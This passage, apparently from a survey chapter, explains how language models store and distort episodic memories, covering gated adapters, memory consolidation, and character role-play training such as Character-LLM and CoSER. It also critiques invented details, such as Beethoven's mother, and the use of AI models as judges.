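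The experiment is therefore a warning about training on question-and-answer pairs, which performed well in Back and colleagues' tests, because pairs that always have an answer teach the model to answer. It shows less about what a model could retain from the book itself, reworded and mixed with questions of every kind. Two later projects used the benchmark to test memory stored outside the model instead. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025) ran a retrieval system on the 200-chapter book and on a version with 2,000 chapters, and *LMEB* (2026) turned the events into a test for search programs.

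### An adapter for every event

If events blur because they share the same weights, each could have weights of its own. Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Knowledge Injection in Gated LLMs*, built a system on this principle and called it MEGa. For every event they train a new adapter and store a key, which is an embedding of the event computed by the model itself. When a question q arrives, the system compares its embedding f(q) with all the keys K and gives each adapter a weight g:

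g = softmax(β f(q)ᵀK)

W' = W + Σ gᵢAᵢBᵢ

The softmax function turns the similarities into positive numbers that add up to one. With a high β, nearly all the weight goes to the best match, and with a low β, several adapters contribute.

Pan and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on 20 fictional characters. Each character had 50 events, such as a basketball game or a trip to the Alps. Each event was described in a paragraph of about 42 words, with nine paraphrases. The model received the events one after another and could not revisit earlier ones.

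| Method | Correct answers after 50 events |
|---|---|
| One adapter after another, each merged into the model | 0.8% |
| Full fine-tuning, one event after another | 12.6% |
| Full fine-tuning on all events together | 54.8% |
| MEGa, answering directly | 72.5% |
| MEGa, reciting the event and then answering | 80.7% |
| Retrieval | 82.6% |

The models that learned the events in sequence without gates often retold the latest event, regardless of the question. MEGa's main weakness was choosing among its adapters. It picked the right one 85 per cent of the time, and when it did, it recalled the event closely. Reciting the whole event before answering helped because the text was then in the prompt, where the model could use all of it.

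MEGa keeps episodes apart by working much like a retrieval index whose records are sets of weights, so a user could delete an episode by discarding its adapter. In this comparison, retrieval with the same embeddings answered slightly more questions. Storing the records as weights also takes a lot of space. Pan and colleagues used rank 128 on all the feed-forward blocks. If that covers the three matrices in each block, one adapter has about 226 million parameters for a paragraph of 42 words, and fifty adapters have 11 billion, more than the model they attach to. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the system grows with every memory.

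Separate storage also makes it harder to connect events. On questions that require combining two events, MEGa mixed adapters and got 49.6 per cent right, compared with 54.4 per cent for full fine-tuning on everything together. No test question was about which event came first. The later *MeMo* (2026) puts all the new knowledge into one separate memory model, which the main model queries. This leaves the main model's weights unchanged and works with commercial models, but its tests likewise measure question answering over documents.

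### A fast store and a slow learner

Pan and colleagues took their inspiration from the theory of complementary learning systems, which dates from the 1990s. It holds that fast and slow learning don't fit well in one network, so the brain divides them between the hippocampus and the neocortex. The hippocampus needs only a single exposure to store an experience, while the neocortex changes a little with each of many experiences. During rest, the hippocampus replays stored experiences, which gives the neocortex the repetition it needs. One piece of evidence is that people with hippocampal damage may lose recent memories but keep old ones.

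The neuroscientists Eleanor Spens and Neil Burgess simulated a version of this theory with images in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (2024). Their fast store was a modern Hopfield network, which memorises a pattern in one step and later completes it from a fragment. They simulated replay by giving the network random noise, which makes it settle on one of its stored patterns. They used the replayed images to train a second network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it. As this second network took over recall, the recalled images depended more on what images of that kind usually look like.

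Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, extended the idea to stories and used Mistral 7B, an ordinary language model, as the neocortex. A story passes through their system as follows:

1. A small network compresses the story into one vector, the gist, which takes up the space of a single token in a prompt.
2. The language model scores how poorly it can predict each phrase of the story from the gist. The fast store keeps the gist along with the most surprising phrases.
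3. To recall the story, the system finds the stored gist closest to the question. The language model then writes the story out again from the gist and the phrases, filling the gaps with what it finds likely.
4. For consolidation, the researchers fine-tune the language model on these rebuilt stories with a rank-64 adapter. They assume that the record in the fast store then fades, and test the language model alone by giving it the first line.

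The consolidated memory is thus learned from a reconstruction of the episode. Spens and Burgess ran 500 five-sentence stories through the system, storing only the gist to make its effects easier to see. In one story, Jane oversleeps on the first day of a new job and arrives an hour late. The version rebuilt from the gist added that she had trouble finding the office and got lost. Late in consolidation, the language model's version was that Jane overslept and failed to find the office. After the researchers trained the model on many more stories, its version was that Jane was saving up for a house.

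Before consolidation, the model answered that traffic had made Jane late, which was a reasonable guess. Afterwards it correctly answered that she had overslept. The model would pass a test made only of such questions, but when asked to tell the story, it added an incident that never happened. Across the 500 stories, an AI judge rated the consolidated versions as less concrete, detailed and specific than the originals. Its ratings showed a similar decline between people's written accounts of events in their own lives and their retellings months later.

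### How a retelling drifts

In his 1932 book *Remembering*, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described having students read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story about a man who joins a war party, and retell it after various intervals. Their versions moved towards what was familiar to them. Spens and Burgess repeated this with five copies of Mistral 7B. They first trained each copy on 1,000 Wikipedia articles about one subject: politics, health, the universe, sport or nature. Then they trained it on Bartlett's story, this time in the original wording so that compression could not cause any errors. Finally, they gave each copy the story's opening words and let it continue.

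The embeddings of 100 retellings from each copy lay closer to the average embedding of that copy's Wikipedia articles than the original story's did. The words added in the retellings also reflected the articles' subject. In one retelling from the copy trained on health, a doctor bandages the wounded man and gives him medicine for the pain. In one from the copy trained on sport, the men go to a field and play football, and the team from Egulac, the hero's village, wins.

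Both examples come from sampling at a temperature of 1. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely tokens. The program divides each token's raw score z by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a model completes "ferry to" with "Split" 90 per cent of the time and "Hvar" 10 per cent of the time at a temperature (T) of 1. The chance of "Hvar" falls to about 1 per cent at T = 0.5 and rises to 19 per cent at T = 1.5. A story contains many such choices, and a wrong one affects everything after it. With ten choices, the chance of at least one error is 65 per cent at T = 1 and about 11 per cent at T = 0.5. Spens and Burgess varied the temperature from 0 to 1.5 and found more new words in the story at higher settings. The retellings were distorted even when the model always took the most likely token,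 so a low temperature reduces distortion but doesn't eliminate it.

Counting new words is a rough measure, because a harmless synonym counts as much as an added event such as a football match. In a further experiment, the researchers tested how plots changed in recall by cutting some short stories off before the end and adding irrelevant text to others. The system tended to finish the cut stories and drop the additions, as people do with films. For example, one story broke off while a guitarist was auditioning for a band, and in the recalled version he got in.

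### From the brain model to working systems

Spens and Burgess call their work a model of psychological data, and they do not argue that modern language models mirror the brain. They point out that the standard way of training networks is biologically implausible. Their simulated neocortex also forgot old stories faster than people do.

The drift in Bartlett's story was measured in a real language model with a common kind of adapter, so the result would stand even if the theory of the brain were wrong. A model that has partly learned a text fills the gaps with whatever its other training makes likely, and its output doesn't mark which parts it filled in. If someone fine-tunes a general-purpose model on a diary, the model will probably fill gaps in the diary's account of a ferry trip or a wedding with details typical of such events.

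How far the drift would go in practice is less certain, because the experiment used one story and a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. The model was also trained for ten passes on a single subject just before the story, which gave that subject unusual influence. Xu and colleagues' adapters could reproduce much longer texts word for word after enough training, so drift is a sign of incomplete learning rather than a fixed property of weights.

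Much of the distortion in the full system also comes from choices that engineers needn't copy. Spens and Burgess are modelling a brain with limited room, so their fast store compresses each event and then loses it. A company can keep the original log for years at little cost, train on it directly and check the model's answers against it. The theory would then imply that a working system should keep its fast store. Dorovatas and colleagues propose something close to this, an outside store with occasional training.

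Spens and Burgess suggest that a trained model could tell a memory from an invention by using its own prediction error, which tends to be lower on sequences from its training data. They compare this to a sense of familiarity, and note that a plausible invention can also seem familiar. They add that a memory might count as episodic only if recall includes some unique detail stored at the time. By that standard, even an accurate retelling from the weights could be general knowledge about the model's past rather than an episodic memory.

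### Size, repetition and dates

Larger models might do better. Size made a clear difference with the diaries, where the largest model had only about 3 billion parameters. The other fine-tuning experiments used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, or GPT-4o-mini, all released in 2023 or 2024. None of these experiments tested how well a leading 2026 model would retain a book after training, so their failures don't show that such a model would also fail.

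Repetition alone looks less promising. After thirty passes, GPT-4o-mini was good at the questions it had repeated but bad at recognising a missing event. Repetition may still be a useful first stage. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models first memorised pairs of names linked by a meaningless token, then trained on a small subset of the pairs with meaningful prompts. Even one well-chosen prompt let the models use the other memorised pairs. These were isolated facts, but the diary models also succeeded after practising the question on other people's entries. An obvious next step for the book test is to train a model on order questions about some of the books and test it on the rest.

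Memory for dates is harder to judge from these experiments. Every chapter of Huet and colleagues' book states its date, yet the fine-tuned model could not produce a single complete chronology. This is weak evidence that it failed to retain the dates, because it had never been trained to give more than one answer. The diarists' numbered entries were recalled in order. Because of the reversal curse, a diary prepared for training should also put the date before the event in some sentences and after it in others. The model could then order two events correctly by recalling and comparing their dates, so it would need only two dated facts.

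## Character-LLM: training a model on a reconstructed life

Few people a developer might want a model to imitate have left a diary like Ana's. In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) instead had one language model write scenes from a person's life, then trained another model on those scenes. Their nine subjects included Beethoven, Socrates, Martin Luther King and two characters from the Harry Potter novels.

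At the time, developers usually made a chatbot play a character by describing the character in the prompt. Shao and colleagues thought a description was not enough. They argued that people's personalities grow out of their experiences, so a model should learn a character from events, including what the character thought and felt. They call writing scenes of these events "experience reconstruction" and fine-tuning on them "experience upload". *BOOKMARKS* (2026), a paper on memory for role-playing models, still cites their study for the idea of training a character into a model's weights.

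### From an encyclopedia article to a script

GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, wrote all the training data:

1. The researchers used the person's Wikipedia article as a profile, if there was one, and gave GPT-3.5 one passage of it at a time.
2. For each passage, GPT-3.5 listed 20 scenes that could have taken place, such as chats, debates and speeches. Each had only a location and a short background.
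3. GPT-3.5 expanded each scene into a script with dialogue. The script included the main character's private thoughts, but nobody else's.
4. GPT-3.5 also wrote a small set of protective scenes, in which someone asks the character about things he or she could not know.

The instructions required GPT-3.5 to base the scenes only on the passage, but also to be creative and to write at least 1,200 words per script. A Wikipedia passage doesn't contain enough information to fill twenty such scripts, which total at least 24,000 words, so GPT-3.5 had to invent the rest.

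One sample scene is about Beethoven's childhood music lessons. According to the Wikipedia passage, the lessons often reduced him to tears, and a teacher named Pfeiffer sometimes dragged him from his bed to the keyboard at night. The script includes Pfeiffer's night-time visit and adds the boy's thoughts, such as wishing he could sometimes be a normal child. In another scene, Beethoven and Joseph Haydn argue one evening in Vienna about how to play an unnamed piece. They play it together, and Haydn then calls Beethoven a true genius. Beethoven did study with Haydn, but GPT-3.5 made up the argument and the compliment.

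The protective scenes address what Shao and colleagues call character hallucination, in which a role-playing model gives information that its character could not have known. For example, a model pre-trained on text about computers may explain them while playing Beethoven. In a protective scene, an invented visitor tries to provoke the character into discussing things from another era, or relationships that never existed, and the character reacts with confusion or annoyance. Each character had fewer than 100 of these scenes.

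### Training nine models

| Character | Scenes | Words | Interview questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleopatra | 1,400 | 723,000 | 148 |
| Lord Voldemort | 1,400 | 599,000 | 132 |
| Spartacus | 1,400 | 646,000 | 144 |
| Hermione Granger | 1,500 | 628,000 | 173 |
| Isaac Newton | 1,600 | 772,000 | 145 |
| Julius Caesar | 1,600 | 820,000 | 142 |
| Ludwig van Beethoven | 1,600 | 663,000 | 132 |
| Socrates | 1,600 | 896,000 | 144 |
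| Martin Luther King | 2,200 | 1,038,000 | 147 |
| Average or total | 1,600 on average | 754,000 on average | 1,307 in total |

The scenes average about 470 words, far fewer than the prompt specified. Together, one character's scenes are about as long as the life story in the adapter calculation above. But here the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of LLaMA 7B, Meta's 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, so capacity was not a concern.

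Character-LLM trained a separate copy of the model for each character, because preliminary tests suggested this made the role-playing more accurate. Each copy went through its character's scenes ten times in batches of 64, which is about 250 training steps for an average character. Training each copy took about an hour on eight A100 graphics processors.

During training, Shao and colleagues also measured the model's perplexity on scenes they had held back. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a lower figure means better predictions. The model's perplexity kept rising, which is a sign of over-fitting, where a model learns its training scenes at the expense of predicting new ones. Engineers often stop training at this point, but the researchers continued because the answers seemed better in their preliminary experiments. They chose by hand between the versions saved after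 five and ten passes through the training data, using ten questions.

Over-fitting may not be a fault when the aim is to remember particular scenes, but it also strengthens the model's memory of the details GPT-3.5 invented for them. Documented facts still have an advantage. A fact from one Wikipedia passage can appear in up to 20 scenes in different words, so the model may see it 200 times. A detail invented for a single scene might appear only ten times, always in the same words. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that the model would recall the documented fact more easily when questioned, unless GPT-3.5 invented the same detail repeatedly.

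### The interviews

ChatGPT wrote most of the test questions too. The researchers checked the questions for one character and removed the off-topic ones. Of the 1,307 questions, 857 stood alone and 450 were part of longer interviews. In the interviews, ChatGPT played a curious man who asked follow-up questions whenever an answer lacked detail.

The prompt gave the trained models a name, a place and a situation, but no biography, so the facts in their answers had to come from the weights. Shao and colleagues compared them with ChatGPT and with Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two chat models that other groups had fine-tuned from the same LLaMA 7B. The prompts for these three models included a short biography.

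GPT-3.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 7 on five criteria:

| Criterion | What a high score meant |
|---|---|
| Memorization | The answer gives true and detailed facts about the character |
| Values | It reflects the character's convictions |
| Personality | It reflects the character's manner and preferences |
| Hallucination | It avoids knowledge that the character would not have |
| Stability | The model stays in character through a long interview |

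The trained models scored higher than Alpaca and Vicuna on every measure except values, and about as well overall as ChatGPT, a much larger model. Shao and colleagues suspect that shorter answers lowered their models' scores on values.

These results don't establish how much of the memory came from the scenes. All nine characters are famous, and LLaMA had already read about them in pre-training. There is some evidence that fine-tuning helped. When asked about Beethoven's parents, Vicuna described a father who was often absent and not much involved in his musical education, even though it had a biography in its prompt. The trained model described a harsh father who beat him over his mistakes. But the study didn't train a control model on the Wikipedia articles alone, so it can't separate the effect of the scenes from the effect of the facts in them. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided the problem of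 prior knowledge by using invented people.

Shao and colleagues demonstrate the effect of protective scenes by asking a model playing Beethoven how to write a quick sort, a standard method of putting a list in order, in the programming language Python. The version trained without protective scenes answered the question, while the version trained with them said it didn't understand and asked for an explanation. They conclude that fewer than 100 scenes are enough to reduce character hallucination without harming the rest of the performance.

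Two answers don't show how often each version would refuse. Alpaca, which had no such training, also failed to understand the Python question when playing King. The trained models still made mistakes of this kind. Caesar said he had driven a "Quadracycle" the day before and complained about the cost of maintaining it. Voldemort named *The Wizard of Oz* as his favourite film because it reminded him of his journey home, though he correctly said he had never been on a plane.

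In the published examples, Socrates and Cleopatra both say they come from Rome. This is probably a copying error in the paper, because all four models' answers for both match the ones for Caesar word for word.

The problem extends beyond modern inventions. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Staying In Character* that parametric memory can also let a character in a novel use facts from outside his or her own perspective.

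### GPT-3.5 as writer, judge and baseline

GPT-3.5 wrote the training scenes, scored the answers and, as ChatGPT, was also one of the models compared. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what can happen when the same model writes training data and judges the result. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained smaller "student" models on each set of answers and had the three large models judge the students against one another.

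For each student, the researchers compared the win rate its own teacher gave it with the average of that rate and another judge's. When GPT-4o and Gemini judged students based on Mistral 7B, each teacher's rate for its own student was 23.6 per cent above the average. There was almost no such bias between GPT-4o and Llama. The bias tended to be greatest for the smallest students, and it grew with the share of synthetic text in the training data. It was much stronger after ordinary fine-tuning than after training on preferences between pairs of answers.

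Most of these conditions apply to the character models, which were fairly small and learned from GPT-3.5's text by ordinary fine-tuning. But Li and colleagues did not test GPT-3.5 or these characters, and it is hard to say which model a bias would have favoured. A judge may also prefer its own writing, which would have helped ChatGPT. Li and colleagues class Alpaca and Vicuna as students of GPT-4, another OpenAI model, so the judge may have favoured those two as well.

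GPT-3.5 may not have been a competent judge. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a line of dialogue and asked which of several characters was speaking. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8 per cent of the time. Twenty volunteers averaged 90.8 per cent on a sample of questions that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had answered wrongly with high confidence.

Zhou and colleagues argue that a judge must be able to recognise who is speaking to assess how well someone plays a role. Their test somewhat exaggerates how weak models are at this, because they kept only questions on which a strong model had been unsure. Recognising a speaker is also a different task from checking an answer against a biography, and models have improved since. But GPT-3.5 was older and weaker than the best model Zhou and colleagues tested, and Shao and colleagues did not check its scores against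 human ratings. They considered human evaluation too difficult, because few people know enough about the characters, and relied on published examples instead.

A model can also raise its memorization score by inventing details that the profile neither confirms nor rules out. GPT-3.5 had to check whether answers were consistent with the profile, but also to treat detailed answers as more factual than generic ones. The hallucination criterion may not catch these inventions, because it covers knowledge outside the character's scope, and a false statement about the character's own childhood is not obviously outside it. A model could therefore score well on both criteria while making up the character's past. The method is still in use. *Towards Customized Multimodal Role-Play* (2026) has a newer model, Qwen3, score memorization and personality from 1 to 7, with a prompt based on the one from 2023.

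### Beethoven's mother

When asked about his parents, the trained Beethoven model described his mother as gentle and loving. It said she had been a great help during his early years in Vienna and had worked there as a seamstress to make ends meet.

Maria Magdalena van Beethoven died of tuberculosis in Bonn on 17 July 1787. Earlier that year, her son had spent about two weeks in Vienna, but he didn't settle there until November 1792, more than five years after her death. She therefore could not have supported him there, even if she did sew in Bonn.

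Shao and colleagues present this answer as a success. They acknowledge that ChatGPT was correct about the father, but note that it used almost the same words as Wikipedia. They consider their own model's answer closer to that of a real person because it contains memories and emotions. Their model's answer fits the historical record well on the father, but what it says about the mother is hallucinated recall.

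The seamstress could have come from the training data. GPT-3.5 may have written a scene in which Beethoven's mother sews for a living in Vienna, perhaps because it was adding a relative for him to talk to and got the dates wrong. Ten passes over such a scene could have fixed the detail in the weights. In that case, the model learned the false memory during training and repeated it accurately when questioned.

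Or the model may have invented her while answering. "My early years in Vienna" is a likely phrase in an account of Beethoven's life, and a poor mother who takes in sewing is a stock figure in fiction. The model could have combined the two, much as the model in Spens and Burgess filled gaps in its retellings with details that its other training made likely.

Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers set the temperature to only 0.2. At that setting, the model mostly generated words to which it assigned a high probability, but this doesn't explain why those words were probable.

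Shao and colleagues do not trace the detail, and its source remains unresolved. The training scenes may show where it came from, and the public repository for *Character-LLM* links to them for all nine characters. Searching only for "seamstress" could miss scenes that mention mending or needlework instead. If a scene puts her in Vienna, the detail probably came from GPT-3.5. If a scene has her sewing in Bonn, the trained model probably changed the city. If no scene mentions sewing, the trained model probably made it up while answering. A stronger test would be to remove any suspicious scenes, retrain the model and repeat the question.

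Other published answers contain similar errors:

| Character | Answer from the trained model | The record |
|---|---|---|
| Beethoven | He met Mozart again after becoming a well-known composer | Mozart died in 1791, before Beethoven moved to Vienna |
| King | The march on Washington for "jobs and freedom" took place in 1968 | It took place in August 1963 |
| Caesar | He chose to remain unmarried rather than marry Cleopatra | He was already married to Calpurnia |
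| Hermione | She joined a society for the welfare of house-elves after researching an article | In the novels, she founds it at school |

ChatGPT, with a biography in its prompt, correctly said that Hermione had founded the society. King's answer suggests that not all such errors come from false training scenes, because one of his scenes is set at the march and gives the right date, 28 August 1963. The model may have confused the march with the campaign in Washington that King was planning in 1968, or another scene may have had the wrong year.

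The Mozart answers came from a long interview in which ChatGPT kept asking for more detail. The model first said that it had met Mozart once, then mentioned the second meeting two questions later. Soon afterwards, it named eight piano sonatas that Mozart had supposedly inspired and claimed they had appeared only after Beethoven's death. Publishers had in fact issued all eight during Beethoven's lifetime. Pressing a model for details like this gives it many opportunities to invent them.

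The researchers chose which examples to print, so these don't provide an error rate. Anyone could estimate one by checking a random sample of the answers against reliable biographies.

### False memories in the training data

Shao and colleagues expected the Wikipedia profiles to keep GPT-3.5 from making things up, but one of their sample scenes includes an invented bargain. Hermione and Harry Potter are in the village of Godric's Hollow, where Voldemort's snake has attacked Harry and his wand has snapped, much as in the novel. Hermione then offers to lead Voldemort to a hidden object if he lets them go, and he agrees. In the novel, they escape just as he arrives, without any bargain.

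A model trained on this script learns the broken wand and the bargain in the same way, because the script has no labels showing which details come from the profile and which GPT-3.5 added.

Writing scenes carries more of this risk than the rewriting methods described earlier. EntiGraph also expanded its source enormously, but its prompts called only for analysis of the text. A script must include what people said and thought, which an encyclopedia rarely records. Even if Beethoven's Wikipedia article had 20,000 words, his scenes would be 33 times as long. Much of the extra text must be repetition, GPT-3.5's own knowledge of Beethoven, or invention.

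The inventions do no harm in some uses. Shao and colleagues wanted believable characters, partly for video games, where a character's past can be made up. They also suggest that letting great minds of the past draw on modern knowledge could be an opportunity. But they propose using such models in social science research too, where a false past could mislead people. They acknowledge that scenes based on a short profile can't represent a whole life, and they recommend using biographies and interviews as well.

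The danger is greater with a private person. Suppose a developer finds Ana's entry about the ferry too short and asks a language model to write the scene on the quay. The script includes an invented quarrel between Ana and her sister over the missed boat. A model trained on it may later describe the quarrel to Ana's family, who can't check it in an encyclopedia. They may believe it because the rest of the story is true.

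A developer could reduce the risk by having a second model list the factual claims in each script and compare them with the source before training. The developer could then delete claims that contradict the source and record those the source doesn't mention, which would help trace an odd answer back to a script. Protective scenes could also cover ordinary biography. For example, someone might ask Beethoven how his mother liked Vienna, and he would reply that she had died before he moved there. The prompt for protective scenes already mentioned nonexistent relationships, but the examples Shao and colleagues print are mostly about things like programming, cars and planes. It is also easier for a model to learn to act confused about Python than to learn the limits of its character's life story, and adapters trained on private people can likewise fail to abstain.

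Removing everything that the profile doesn't support would strip the scenes of most of their dialogue and all of the private thoughts, and the model might go back to reciting Wikipedia. As a compromise, a developer could let GPT-3.5 invent feelings and small talk, but no events, dates, places or occupations. That rule would keep the boy's wish for a normal childhood and exclude any scene with a seamstress in Vienna.

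## What later character models take in

A model playing Charles Darwin needs his manner of speaking, his biography, the limits of his knowledge and his beliefs about the world. Shao and colleagues expected one set of scenes to teach a model everything about a character. Later experiments have tested these four components separately and shown that a model can learn one while learning very little of the others.

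### Voice

Developers can take dialogue from novels instead of having a language model invent it. *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract 29,798 conversations from 771 well-known books, along with profiles of 17,966 characters. The spoken lines are the novelists' own, but Claude inferred some of the thoughts and gestures. The researchers then fine-tuned the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on 90 per cent of the books. In each training example, the model was given a scene and a character's profile and learned to produce that character's lines. One model thus learned to play thousands of characters, though the prompt still included the character's profile.

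For the test, each model acted out 200 conversations from the last tenth of the books, playing all the characters in turn. GPT-4o compared the results with the originals and deducted points for flaws. Three people also rated some of the scenes from 1 to 10. BLEU, an older measure, counts the words and short phrases that a text shares with the original.

| Model | GPT-4o's score | BLEU | Human rating |
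|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| CoSER 8B | 56.5 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.5 | 4.8 | – |
| CoSER 70B | 59.1 | 10.1 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

Fine-tuning roughly doubled the overlap in wording but raised GPT-4o's score by only about 3.5 points. The trends were similar for books left out of training, so the models seem to have learned mainly how people talk in novels and less about particular characters.

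The larger fine-tuned model scored slightly below GPT-4o, which was only given a prompt, when GPT-4o was the judge, but well above it when people were. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favours writing like its own. Its rankings of pairs of models matched people's 68.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.3 per cent for BLEU. The human ratings cover only 60 scenes, each rated by one person.

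When Wang and colleagues removed private thoughts from the training data, the larger model's score fell from 59.1 to 56.0, which supports Shao and colleagues' decision to include such thoughts in their scripts. Wang and colleagues also argue that real dialogue is better than synthetic dialogue, because Higgs-Llama-3-70B, which other developers fine-tuned on synthetic conversations, scored below the plain Llama 3.1 70B. But Higgs, judging by its name, is based on the older Llama 3, which could also explain the difference.

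Two sample scenes in *ACTOR* (2026) show what the training fixes. In a conversation about a model of a dome, an untrained Qwen 2.5 7B has a character address himself by name, and then both characters describe almost the same handshake. CoSER 8B avoids these mistakes and has someone ask about the dome's shape, but the characters soon turn to general reassurance.

In these experiments the voice belongs to a role that the prompt assigns. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, tried to make it the model's default. They gave three small models eleven temperaments, such as sarcastic, poetic and loving. For each temperament they wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. A larger model then answered questions with the constitution in its prompt, while the small model answered the same questions without it. The researchers trained the small model on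 these pairs with direct preference optimization, which has this loss:

L = −log σ(β[(log p(y⁺) − log p₀(y⁺)) − (log p(y⁻) − log p₀(y⁻))])

In this formula, y⁺ is the in-character answer and y⁻ is the small model's usual answer. The probabilities p come from the model in training, and p₀ from the same model before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, sets how sharply the loss responds to changes in the probabilities. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the in-character answer and less likely to give its usual one. Ordinary fine-tuning on the in-character answers would directly make only those answers more likely, without directly making the usual ones less likely.

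In a second stage, each model wrote 10,000 descriptions of itself and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on these. To test whether the temperament would last, they had the original model write a first answer in its usual helpful tone, then had the trained model respond to "Tell me more". A classifier tried to identify the temperament from the second answer. Its F1 scores were 0.66 to 0.84 for models trained only in the first stage and 0.86 to 0.95 for models trained in both.

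The training mostly changed how the models spoke. When asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, casual and poetic versions of Llama 3.1 8B all refused, as the original did, but each in its own style.

### Biography

The temperaments did not include a past, but the models made up parts of one in the second stage. When asked for an encyclopedia-style biography of itself, the easy-going Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Texts like this became training data. The joke is harmless, but a developer who used the same step for Ana would be training a model on details it had made up about her.

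Invented details can also enter the training data when a stronger model writes the answers. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 answer questions as Darwin. One answer describes the smell of Brazil's forests, which he first encountered as "a young man of two-and-twenty". Darwin turned 23 on 12 February 1832, and his ship, the *Beagle*, reached Brazil later that month. The error is small, but like the one about Beethoven's mother, it is specific, plausible and unmarked.

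For famous characters, much of the biography is in the weights before fine-tuning begins. Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, measured this with a method called RoleFact, which edits a character's answer before the user sees it:

1. The model drafts an answer using a profile of the character and passages retrieved from the script.
2. It splits the draft into single facts and checks each one against the retrieved passages.
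3. If the passages don't support a fact, the program asks the model several times whether the fact fits the story. The fact stays if the share of "yes" answers reaches a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.6.
4. The model rewrites the answer without the facts that failed.

With GPT-3.5, evidence supported 72 per cent of the facts in the answers to a set of misleading questions. This fell to 56 per cent when the researchers removed names from the prompts, so that the model could draw little on information about the story from its training. Removing the retrieved passages instead lowered it to 58 per cent, and removing only the profile lowered it to 64 per cent. Parametric memory therefore contributed about as much as retrieval. The scores were lower for minor characters, who probably appear less in a model's training data.

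Fine-tuning on dialogue does not remove the need for retrieval either. Wang and colleagues found that adding a character's past experiences and conversations to the prompt consistently helped the models, especially CoSER 70B. They also report that their models were better at recalling characters' own words, such as a line by Lysa Arryn from the *Game of Thrones* novels. But they had kept the test scenes out of the training data, so the model may have learned the line in pre-training, and fine-tuning may only have made the model more likely to use it.

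### The limits of a character's knowledge

Shao and colleagues used protective scenes to train a model playing Beethoven not to understand Python. It is harder for a model to play a character at one moment in a story whose ending was in its training data. In an example from *TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a model playing Harry Potter in his fifth year at school mentions his marriage to Ginny Weasley, which takes place years later.

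Ahn and colleagues wrote 10,895 questions for 14 characters from four series of novels, each set at a particular moment in the story. Some ask about events that haven't happened yet, which the character should not know about. Others ask whether the character saw a past event, which may have happened elsewhere. Others test general knowledge of the past, and some of these contain a false premise, such as asking Harry how he joined Slytherin, a school house he was never in. They also classified Shao and colleagues' 1,307 questions and found only 57 about things in the character's future, all of them from a different era or story.

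They tested four models on a sample of 600 questions. The prompt named the moment and told the model not to mention anything later. These are the percentages of GPT-4o's answers that respected the character's knowledge, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo with the correct information in front of it:

| Question about | Prompt only | With retrieval up to that moment | With "narrative experts" |
|---|---|---|---|
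| The future | 46 | 51 | 94.5 |
| A past event the character missed | 74 | 74 | 84 |
| A past event the character attended | 90 | 92 | 83 |
| General knowledge of the past | 65.5 | 74.5 | 68.5 |

With ordinary prompting or retrieval, none of the four models scored above 51 per cent on questions about the character's future. Retrieval without a cut-off lowered scores, taking GPT-4 Turbo from 46.5 to 33.5 per cent, because the search could fetch the event the character shouldn't know about.

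The narrative experts are extra calls to the same model. One call identifies the book and chapter of the event in the question. If the event is still to come, the program adds an instruction not to answer. Another call checks whether the character was present. These calls more than doubled GPT-4o's score on future events, so the order of events in these famous books must already have been available in its weights, though GPT-4o often failed to use that knowledge when simply playing the character. The extra calls also made the model wrongly deny some events that the character had attended. The judge gave slightly lower marks for personality, partly because a character who says "I don't know what you mean" reveals less personality.

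Ahn and colleagues did not test fine-tuned characters, because their questions cover 219 different moments and each might need its own model. Training only on the earlier books would not solve the problem for Harry Potter, because pre-training already included the later ones. This approach would work better for Ana, because if the adapter's training data ends on 2 March, the model has had no training on the ferry, though it could still generate a false account of it.

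Sadeq and colleagues tested a similar problem on film and play scripts, using a dataset of 72,000 interview questions and lines of dialogue. Some questions mix up stories, such as one that asks Anakin from *Star Wars* about his friendship with Spock from *Star Trek*. For these, RoleFact raised the share of supported facts in GPT-3.5's answers from 61 to 72 per cent. For questions about a particular scene, it reduced facts about the character's future from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 answers. When the model had to continue a dialogue, the number fell from 57.2 to 38.5.

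Many slips remained, perhaps partly because of how the third step is worded. It checks whether a fact fits the story but doesn't specify a point in the story, so a well-known later event can pass. A stricter threshold removed more slips but also left the characters with less to say.

These figures are all from 2024 and involve models that are now old, so they don't show how often a current model would slip. Research on the problem has continued, and *ArcANE* (2026), for example, examines whether role-playing models stay in character at the right time.

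### Belief

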